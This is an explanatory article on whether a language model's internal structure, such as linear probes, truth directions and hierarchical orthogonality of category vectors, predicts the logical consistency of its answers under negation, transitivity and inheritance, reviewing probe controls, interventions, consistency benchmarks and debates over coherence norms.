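# Whether a language model's internal consistency predicts the logical consistency of its answers

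## What internal and behavioral consistency mean

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People read its answers as statements about the world, but those statements are not always logically consistent with each other. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a question-answering model that accepted that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, then denied that sparrows have feet. Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers the model computes while processing them, and the classifier correctly marks all three statements as true. The model's internal numbers would then distinguish truth from falsehood even though its answers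 contradict each other.

Researchers have found that the internal directions a language model uses to represent categories can form something like a taxonomy. In one such pattern, called hierarchical orthogonality, a category's direction is perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes a subcategory within it. Researchers have also found a single direction along which true and false statements separate. Evaluators want to know whether this kind of structure predicts answers that are logically consistent under negation, transitivity and the inheritance of properties from a category to its members. They can't ask a model every question, and a reliable internal sign of consistency would cover some of the questions they don't ask. Inspecting a model's internals requires access to its weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. It is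 not yet known whether this evidence applies to the larger closed systems that most people use.

### Hidden states, answers and probes

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update in a form that simplifies to

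h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The vector h_ℓ is a token's hidden state at layer ℓ. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what the token's vector already contains.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final token's hidden state with a stored output vector for each token in its vocabulary: it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Each product is a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For a yes-or-no question only the difference between two scores matters, the logit margin:

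logit(YES) − logit(NO) ≈ u · h, where u = w_YES − w_NO

Here w_YES and w_NO are the output vectors of the two answer tokens. A two-way answer is therefore close to a fixed linear readout of the hidden state. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a study of predictions from medical notes, uses this point to explain how a model's answer relates to a probe.

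A direction here is a vector used to measure hidden states. The dot product of a hidden state with that vector measures how far the state lies along the direction. Many researchers suppose that models encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this hypothesis, that directions best describe every concept, from a weaker version that covers only some concepts, and they list counterexamples to the strong version.

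A linear probe is a direction, w, that a researcher fits to labelled examples. The researcher runs true and false statements through the model, records the hidden state h for each one at a single layer, and fits a logistic regression, p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe does not change the model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) takes the probe's prediction and the model's answer from the same run to compare them item by item.

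A hidden state of two numbers shows how a probe and the model's answer can disagree. Let h = (2, −1), let the probe's direction be w = (1, 0) with no offset, and let the answer direction be u = (0, 1). The probe's score is 2, well on the "true" side, but the logit margin is −1, so the model answers NO. They disagree because the probe's score depends only on the first number in h and the logit margin only on the second. In practice, the probe often reads an earlier layer as well, and the remaining layers can change the hidden state before the model answers. The probe also has an advantage because w, unlike u, was fitted to labelled examples of the task, so a probe that beats the model's answers is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears.

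Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With 100 true and 100 false statements, there are 10,000 pairs of one true and one false statement. Ignoring ties, AUC is the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can reach 1.0 and still misclassify half the statements if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

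### Two kinds of consistency

Behavioral consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to logically related questions can all be true together. It does not depend on whether the answers are correct. For example, a model that says sparrows are not birds and do not have feet gives two wrong but consistent answers. Of the eight ways to answer whether sparrows are birds, whether birds have feet, and whether sparrows have feet, only Yes, Yes, No is a contradiction, assuming "no" to the second question means only that not every bird has feet.

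*Consistency in Language Models*, a review by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), found no agreed definition of consistency. It describes types including negational consistency (opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation), transitive consistency (accepting what follows from a chain of accepted steps) and semantic consistency (the same verdict on two wordings of one claim). These all fit the definition above, because a model that violates any of them has given answers that cannot all be true.

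Representational consistency is the degree to which a model's internal states encode a concept in the same way across logically related inputs. It differs from decodability, which is how well a probe can recover a property from hidden states. Suppose a researcher fits one probe for truth on plain statements and another on negated statements. If each probe sorts its own set without error, truth is fully decodable in both sets. Representational consistency is high if the two probes point in the same direction and low if they are perpendicular, in which case the first probe may do no better than guessing on the second set. Ding and Zhang include a similar requirement in their definition of "encode". The same readout must give the opposite output when a minimal change of wording reverses the right answer, and control readouts of the same shape must perform at chance.

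Measuring one kind of consistency is no substitute for measuring the other. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measure both with one design. They change which statements count as true, then check which other true statements stop counting as true. They check this once with a retrained probe and once with the model's answers to a prompt. They say that probing studies rarely test whether internal structure predicts stable behavior.

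Other researchers use "representational consistency" to mean similarity between models. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* uses the term for agreement between networks that differ only in their initial random seed. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotate the vectors of many models into a common frame and score each input by how closely the models agree on it. That score can be high for an input that every model represents in the same muddled way. The sparrow problem concerns one model and several related statements, so agreement between models does not bear on it directly.

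### Controls for probes

A classifier with thousands of free weights can find a pattern in almost any small data set, so a probe's score means little without a baseline. The easiest way to get one is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out items. The score should fall to chance. If it reliably stays above chance, test items have probably leaked into training, or the procedure has some other flaw.

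In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a more demanding version. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy may be due to its own capacity.

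However, shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything, including wording, so a probe that relies entirely on wording will still pass. If most of the true statements in a data set mention feathers and most of the false ones mention gills, the words alone are enough to tell most of them apart. A text-only baseline reveals this problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical baseline, which turns each prompt into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits the same kind of classifier as the probe. Only the margin by which the probe beats this baseline can count as evidence about the model.

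The remaining comparison is with a randomly initialized model, which has the same architecture but no training. Random weights still map different inputs to different vectors, and a probe can recover a surprising amount of information from them. Belinkov (2021) therefore argues in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that scores on trained models should be compared with scores on random ones. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) turn this comparison into a hypothesis test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They apply the method to B random networks, count those that do at least as well as the trained one, and compute p = (1 + count)/(1 + B). If none of 19 random networks does as well as the trained model, p is 1/20.

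A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a linear probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but a child who gets stuck proves little about the adult. The model's layers above the probe are nonlinear and may extract information that the probe misses.

### Why decodable does not mean used

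A probe that passes all of these controls establishes decodability, but not causal use, which requires that changing the encoded property changes the model's answer in the expected way. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, although nobody uses that information to navigate the city. Hidden states can also carry information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and properties that merely correlate with the one the researcher had in mind. The probe's weights don't show which case applies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that the features that align best with a probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the answer. A researcher has to intervene to find out which ones do.

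Ablation removes a property. With a probe direction w, the researcher replaces the hidden state h by

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves it with no component along w, and then lets the model finish its computation. Steering adds a vector instead, h + αv, where v is often the average hidden state for one kind of input minus the average for another, and α sets the strength. A related method, activation patching, copies all or part of a hidden state from one input into the model's run on another.

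In the two-number example, ablating w turns (2, −1) into (0, −1), so the logit margin is still −1 and the answer is still NO. Steering along w changes only the first number, so the margin stays the same however large α is. Truth is perfectly decodable in this toy model, but at the last layer it has no effect on the answer.

Real interventions are harder to interpret. If an ablation changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If it changes a lot, the researcher may simply have damaged the hidden state. To check for this, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, also remove random subspaces of the same size. Steering can change several features at once, and it can work on one set of prompts but fail on another. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal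 influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

### Three senses of "predicts"

"Internal consistency predicts behavioral consistency" can mean at least three things, so people who agree with the sentence may believe different claims.

One claim is that models with greater internal consistency give more consistent answers. Each model supplies a single data point, so testing this claim requires many models, all measured on the same items. The analysis also has to adjust for size and general accuracy, because longer training on more data could improve internal consistency and answer consistency separately. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and ten models from one family amount to fewer than ten independent cases because they share much of their training data.

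Another claim is about items within a single model, where each item is a group of related questions, such as the three about sparrows. Under this claim, groups with cleaner hidden states get more consistent answers. A researcher can test it by computing an internal score for each group and using AUC to measure how well the score ranks consistent groups above inconsistent ones. Familiarity could also explain a correlation, since a model may have both cleaner hidden states and better answers for sparrows than for an obscure wading bird. The internal score should also be compared with the logit margin, which anyone who can see the output scores can compute directly. An evaluator needs this claim to hold in order to flag doubtful answers one by one, and it can be false even where the claim about models is true.

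The last claim is that changing the internals changes the answers coherently. Suppose a researcher steers the hidden state for "sparrow" away from birds and towards fish. If the model's answers depend on that category information, they should now affirm that a sparrow is a fish and has gills, no longer affirm that it has feathers, and stay the same for questions about Paris. If only the first answer changed, the steering would have influenced the answers, but not coherently. To test this claim, researchers have to ask both related and unrelated questions, and compare the results with those from steering equally strongly in random directions.

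Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The claims about models and about items are associational, so they belong on the lowest rung. The claim about intervention belongs on the second, and correlation alone does not establish it. The third rung is for counterfactual claims about single cases, such as the claim that this model would have said the sparrow has feet on this occasion if its hidden state had differed in a specified way. An average effect over many prompts does not establish a claim of this kind.

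## Testing whether a model's answers are logically consistent

Before asking whether internal structure predicts consistent answers, an evaluator needs a way to score the answers.

### A test for each rule

To test negation, the evaluator asks a model whether a statement is true and whether its negation is true. A consistent model accepts exactly one of them, so a model fails if it accepts both or rejects both. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

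To test transitivity, an evaluator asks the model whether every A is a B, whether every B is a C, and whether every A is a C. The model violates transitivity only if it answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third. The evaluator can report violations as a share of all such sets of questions, or only of the sets where the model accepted both premises. The second measure is usually more informative, because a model that rejects a premise cannot violate transitivity on that set.

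The inheritance test has the same form, but it checks whether the model applies a category's property to its members, as from birds to sparrows. Cheng and colleagues count these failures as failures of transitivity. Researchers studying internals have a reason to count them separately, since a taxonomy of category directions should matter most for what members share with their category. The premise about the category needs the word "all", because "birds fly" is true in ordinary English even though penguins don't. The evaluator should also ask about animals outside the category, such as whether a trout has feathers, or a model that attributes every property to every animal will pass. Even then, a correct answer about sparrows may come from memorized sentences about sparrows, so some experiments use invented animals with made-up names.

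Yes-or-no answers hide smaller conflicts between a model's probabilities. A model that gives S a probability of 0.9 and not-S a probability of 0.4 accepts only S, so it passes the negation test, but its probabilities add up to 1.3. Probability coherence requires P(S) + P(not-S) = 1, so |P(S) + P(not-S) − 1| measures the violation.

To get P(S) from a language model, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that S?" and dividing the probability of all affirmative replies by the probability of all affirmative and negative replies. If "yes" and "no" are the only replies that count, this reduces to

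P(S) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = σ(m)

where m is the logit margin. The two probabilities then add up to 1 exactly when the margin for not-S is minus the margin for S.

### What a model can score without any logic

A model that always says yes never breaks the transitivity rule and passes the inheritance test, because it accepts every conclusion. A model that always says no never breaks the transitivity rule either, because it accepts no premises. Both models fail every negation pair.

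Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of its other answers, and every statement in the chains is true. It accepts both premises in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of chains and denies the conclusion in 10% of those, which is the same as its error rate. On negation pairs, it fails whenever exactly one of its two answers is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

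| Answering pattern | Negation pairs failed | Violations, all chains | Violations, chains with accepted premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always no | 100% | 0% | no such chains |
| Coin flip | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Independently right 90% of the time | 18% | 8.1% | 10% |

A model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies the coherence rule P(S) + P(not-S) = 1, but its probabilities are uninformative. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* for training models directly on consistency, but warn that this could lead to the same problem by making a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would combine consistency training with rewards for helpful, specific answers.

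Models sometimes do give nearly the same answer to every question. In an experiment on where correct internal verdicts get lost, one model answered YES 1,200 times. A consistency score on one rule therefore means little without the scores on the other rules and the overall share of yes answers.

### Scoring a whole set of comparisons

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, supplied formulas for larger sets of answers. In their tests the model compares two items, for example two summaries of an article, and picks the better one. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. The transitivity score is the share of randomly drawn groups of K items that contain no cycle:

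s_tran(K) = (1/M) Σ 1[group i has no cycle]

M is the number of groups drawn, at most 1,000, and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The score depends heavily on K, the number of items. K items form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible sets of answers, and only K! of them amount to a ranking. A model that answered by coin flip would score 75% (6/8) with three items but about 12% (120/1,024) with five.

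For negation, the model compares each pair again under the opposite question, such as which summary is worse. Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the answer reverses as it should:

s_neg = (1/(N(N−1))) Σ 1[F̃(i, j) = ¬F(i, j)]

Here N is the number of items, the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items, F is the model's original answer, ¬F is the reverse of that answer, and F̃ is the model's answer to the opposite question. Random answers score 50% on average.

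In comparisons, the equivalent of an always-yes model is one that always picks the item listed first. If every pair follows the order of one fixed list, this model scores 100% on transitivity because its choices rank the items in list order. Swapping the two items in each pair reveals the bias. Liu and colleagues use "commutativity" for the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap. Llama-2-7B scored 88.3% on transitivity over five summaries but only 57.5% on commutativity.

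In the tests, ten models judged summaries, ranked documents by relevance and ordered events. A good score on one consistency rule did not guarantee a good score on another. On the summaries, Mistral-7B scored 95.1% for transitivity but 51.2% for negation invariance, about what random guessing would score.

### Choices that change the result

A consistency test can use forced-choice or free-text answers. Forced choice is easy to score, but it makes a model guess when it lacks the answer, and those guesses can contradict each other. If "cannot be determined" is also an option, a model that accepts neither S nor not-S may just lack the information to decide. Free text is closer to how people use models, but a person or another model has to judge the answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses another language model to check whether the answers to a question and its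 negated version mean the same thing, a sign that the tested model ignored the negation. The judge's verdicts closely matched human ones.

If all the questions share a prompt, the model can match its later answers to its earlier ones. Separate prompts are a harder test of whether the answers come from a common source. An evaluator also has to decide how many wordings to use. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 21 of 29 models scored at least 10 points lower when the question used "does it not follow" than with other negated forms. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B each dropped by 60 points or more. An evaluator who used only that wording would have concluded that these models can't handle negation, and one who left it out might have missed the problem.

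Liu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning often made models' preferences less transitive. On summaries, Deepseek-chat-v2's transitivity fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. They suspect that models apply slightly different standards to different comparisons when they reason. Results for later models are mixed, as described below. Leaving out written reasoning also makes it easier to compare answers with hidden states, because the answer then comes directly from the hidden state at the end of the prompt rather than after hundreds of generated tokens.

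**Filtering to facts the model has learned.** A model that has learned little about godwits may contradict itself about them because it lacks the facts. Evaluators can ask the premises first and keep only the chains whose premises the model gets right, but one correct answer is weak evidence that the model has learned a fact. If a model has learned 80% of the facts and guesses the rest at even odds, it will answer 90% correctly, and one in nine of those correct answers will be a guess. Asking about each fact in several wordings removes most of the lucky guesses. Filtering also leaves each model with a different and usually easier set of questions, which makes models harder to compare.

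### Separating inconsistency from plain error

If the questions have right answers, every inconsistent set of answers contains at least one error. Inaccuracy alone can therefore produce some inconsistency when questions are related, as it does in the model that is right 90% of the time. Comparing the violation rate with the rate that independent errors would produce is more informative than the violation rate alone. A lower rate means that the model's mistakes tend to be consistent with each other, as they would be if it had a false but coherent picture of birds. A higher rate means that its errors on related questions tend to occur in combinations that conflict.

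*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests consistency with 350 families of questions, each made of a base question and logically related rewordings. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the families. A family has about five questions, so if errors were independent and as rare on the rewordings as on the base questions, roughly 95% of families would have been consistent. Among the types of rewording, consistency was lowest for contrapositives (turning "if it is a sparrow, it is a bird" into "if it is not a bird, it is not a sparrow"), at 72.4%.

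Reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency to 85.4%, though its base accuracy slipped to 96.0%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% on family consistency with or without reasoning. The most consistent model, o4-mini, reached 96.9% with almost the same base accuracy as GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, so accuracy on single questions was a poor predictor of which model would answer consistently.

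Subject matter also affects consistency. *Flip It and Reverse It* (Smith, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, tested four models on everyday decisions, then reordered the options or swapped the premise and the chosen conclusion. The models were fully consistent in 46% to 66% of cases, and all four were more consistent when the relation between premise and choice was more plausible. This resembles the content effect, in which a conclusion's plausibility influences judgments of whether an argument is valid. It could produce a correlation between a model's internals and its answers that is unrelated to logic.

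### Testing the probability axioms

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested probability coherence in September 2026 on Jev, a closed model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off. They used 160 items, some about whether one sentence follows from another and some about medical research. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label they asked, in separate questions, whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 negation pairs.

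The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeated calls to Jev would account for a difference of only about 0.013. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.293 when Li and colleagues computed each probability from the first token of the model's answer, and 0.122 when they asked the model to write the probability out.

The two methods of reading Qwen's answers also produced opposite errors. Judged by its first token, the model answered no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and yes to both in 4. Judged by the probability it wrote, it answered yes to both in 47 pairs and no to both in 10. The weights were the same, so much of the measured inconsistency comes from how the answers were read. The first-token method is the natural one to compare with a probe because it uses the logit margin, but it made Qwen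 look least consistent.

Misreading the word "not" doesn't explain most of the first-token result. When the question named the other two labels instead of using "not" ("is the label either A or B?"), Qwen's probabilities fell even further below what coherence requires. Wording may still matter, since Jev's probabilities for the two equivalent phrasings differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its violation of the negation rule.

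Low confidence was a useful predictor of inconsistency only for Jev, whose violations averaged 0.142 where its confidence in S was lowest and 0.018 where it was highest. Qwen's first-token violations stayed near 0.3 at all confidence levels, so the logit margin would have helped very little in picking out its inconsistent answers.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1. A model that answers 0.5 to everything would fail this check, because its total would be 1.5. The total averaged 1.14 for Jev and 0.71 for Qwen's first-token probabilities.

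### Whether models agree with their own output

Many automated systems have a model produce something and then review it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten frontier models agreed with themselves across the two steps. In one test, a model writes an example of a concept and then judges, in a new prompt, whether it is an example. They ran 3,951 such trials over 491 concepts and corrected the agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance:

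C_adj = (C − p) / (1 − p)

An agreement score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the ten models, the score was 0.89 when the model had produced a valid example and 0.67 when it had deliberately produced an invalid one.

More self-consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes from a set that physicians had validated, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical questions. This result is fragile because it rests on only ten models. Within a single model, how consistently it used a concept did not predict how many mistakes it made with that concept (p = 0.66). Mancoridis and Hitzig also note that their score doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to endorse whatever the model is shown (the always-yes problem).

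Larger and more capable models do better on some consistency tests, but not all. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that they revised their probabilities more coherently when given evidence. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared the smallest and largest models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and found that the rates for transitivity and for mutual exclusivity (not accepting two incompatible claims) moved in opposite directions.

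The best recent results are on well-specified tasks. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gives models one of four formal definitions of "not" and checks whether they apply it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on all four, while the open models in the study scored lower. These two frontier models can therefore follow a stated rule for negation, but the result doesn't show whether they keep to one rule across unrelated prompts. The 60-point drops on "does it not follow" are a reason for caution, although they came from different models on a different task.

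### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

All these tests treat contradiction as a fault, but it is only a fault if a language model is supposed to be consistent, which is disputed.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model isn't irrational for contradicting itself if it has only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that beliefs are supposed to be true, so it is a mistake to believe you are a chef when you aren't, though not to imagine it. The internal states of a purely pretrained model are supposed to match the training text, which often contradicts itself. A model that gives high probability to both a statement and its negation may therefore have learned its data well.

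They reach the opposite conclusion for models trained further to be truthful, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. For probabilities, they use a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce to argue that anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent. Suppose a model gives S a probability of 0.7 and not-S 0.6, and is penalized by the squared distance from the truth. The penalty is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if S is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if S is false. The coherent probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 have lower penalties in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that any incoherent probabilities have a coherent alternative that scores better whether S is true or false.

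The argument's weak premise is that training makes a model aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and a model tuned for truthfulness is still shaped by pretraining, which taught it to imitate text. When it contradicts itself, it may be trying and failing to answer truthfully, or it may be accurately imitating inconsistent text, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Separating the two requires control over the training text. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models on specially designed synthetic text and argue that the resulting models held coherent degrees of belief and revised them rationally. This supports the view that suitable training can produce coherence, but it is weaker evidence about models trained on the web.

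Camila Hernandez Flowerman rejects the premise that language models have beliefs. She argues that their structure rules out belief if belief is subject to any norm at all, even one that is true merely by definition. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the milder position that coherence is best treated as a matter of degree, because nobody explicitly trains these models to keep a coherent system of probabilities and few are exactly coherent.

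Part of the disagreement is about what contradictory answers show. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes coherence one of four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. On that view, contradictory answers suggest that the model has no belief on the matter. Hofweber and colleagues hold that they can also mean the model has beliefs but fails to keep them consistent.

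Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether some of a model's answers predict its others. They asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each case, with cases drawn from kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and they were much less accurate for weaker models. So "belief" is a useful summary of what the strongest models do, at least for questions like these. Predictability is a looser standard than the probability axioms, because the number can predict answers well even when they aren't strictly consistent with each other.

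Even if coherence norms apply, they may have exceptions. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* that moral consistency should give way when there is a recognizable and openly stated reason, and that benchmarks are wrong to reward it unconditionally. Their argument doesn't carry over easily to factual questions, such as whether sparrows have feet.

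People who rely on a model have reason to want coherent answers, whatever the model's internal states turn out to be. If a model gives S a probability of 0.7 and not-S a probability of 0.6, someone who trusts both numbers will pay 70 cents for a bet on S and 60 cents for a bet on not-S, each worth a dollar if it wins. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they will lose 30 cents whether or not S is true.

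## Measuring category structure inside a model

If a model stored "sparrow" as "bird" plus something extra, it would have a natural basis for concluding that sparrows have feathers. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) describe such storage most exactly in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They derived hierarchical orthogonality from a requirement on how category vectors should behave, then looked for it in two open-weight models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

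The measurements covered only the output vectors, also called unembeddings, which turn the last hidden state into a score for each token. These vectors are part of the model's weights, so measuring them requires no prompt. The results therefore concern how a model organizes its vocabulary, which may differ from what its hidden layers do when it processes a question.

### Choosing what counts as perpendicular

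A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its output vectors. Suppose someone multiplies every output vector γ by an invertible matrix A, and every final hidden state h by the inverse transpose of A. All the dot products stay the same,

(A^(−T) h) · (Aγ) = h · γ

so the model gives exactly the same probabilities. But the angles between the output vectors change, and two that were perpendicular may no longer be. Anyone who wants to find meaning in the angles has to choose a version of the space first.

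Park and colleagues want a version in which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They call the dot product in this version the causal inner product, and estimate it by whitening the output vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the output vector of token y, and the mean E[γ] and covariance Cov(γ) are taken over the whole vocabulary. Whitening centers the vectors at the origin and rescales them so that they spread equally in every direction. When Park and colleagues centered Gemma's vectors without rescaling them, hierarchical orthogonality disappeared.

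### From a category to a vector

Adding a vector for "animal" to the hidden state should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds between "dog" and "eagle", or it would be a vector for something narrower than "animal". Adding a vector ℓ changes the logit of token y by ℓ · g(y), so the animal vector has to raise all animal words by the same amount. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable origin and length, a perfect category vector satisfies

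ℓ_w · g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² if y belongs to category w, and 0 if it does not

No trained model will satisfy this exactly. A variant of linear discriminant analysis estimates ℓ_w by finding a direction that separates the category's words from everything else while keeping them close together. This direction is Cov(g_w)† E(g_w), scaled to length 1, where g_w is the whitened vectors of the category's words and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The estimate is this direction multiplied by the average projection of those words onto it. A plain average of the category's word vectors is simpler, but individual words scatter more widely around it.

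### Why a subcategory adds something perpendicular

A three-dimensional example illustrates the whole argument. Let animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0) and bird = (1, 0, 1). The output vectors below satisfy the condition above for all three categories. The other columns show how much adding a vector to the hidden state changes each word's logit.

| Word | Output vector | Adding animal | Adding mammal | Adding mammal − animal |
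|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| eagle | (1, −1, 1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| trout | (1, −1, −1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| teapot | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mammal − animal is (0, 1, 0). Adding it raises mammals, lowers all other animals and leaves teapots alone, so it is the direction for the contrast between mammals and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast. Under the causal inner product, this means the two are perpendicular:

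ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

In the small case, the mammal vector is the animal vector, (1, 0, 0), plus a refinement, (0, 1, 0). The refinement is perpendicular to the animal vector because (1, 0, 0) · (0, 1, 0) = 0. The cosine between animal and mammal is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the categories themselves are not perpendicular.

The same reasoning applies to other pairs. The difference between bird and mammal, (0, −1, 1), is perpendicular to the vector for animal. In a chain of three categories, the step from organism to animal is perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal.

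The vectors for sibling categories should also form a simplex: a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on in higher dimensions. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. The vectors must form a triangle for the model to set the three probabilities freely, and by the previous result that triangle is perpendicular to the vector for animal.

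### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

They first checked whether category vectors exist. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and projected the other 30% onto it, dividing by the vector's squared length so that a perfect member would score 1 and a non-member 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they randomly shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

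They then calculated the effect of adding the direction from one parent category to another. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the difference between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. Adding the direction from fluid to solid changed the difference between solid and fluid words by 9.83, and the difference between crystal and food words by 0.38.

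These averages are less impressive than they look. The change for mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds between two words by more than three. Park and colleagues also fitted these vectors to all the words, including those they compared. The change in a logit difference is the same for any prompt, so this is another calculation on the output vectors and provides no evidence about the model's answers.

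The test of hierarchical orthogonality was the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. This cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy in Gemma, and results were similar for the verb hierarchy and for LLaMA-3-8B.

### Perpendicular by accident

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n in n dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so two unrelated vectors will usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

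*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the first version of the work, argues that this and the whitening step explain the whole result. It presents plots made by running the original code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects. These plots look much like the ones for animals, as do plots made with a random, untrained output matrix.

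The criticism of the simplexes is right. A handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the number Gemma-2B uses, will practically always form a simplex, because nothing makes them line up. Finding that mammal, bird and fish form a triangle is therefore almost no evidence about meaning. Park replied that the theory also predicts that each category's words gather at its own corner, but conceded that in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

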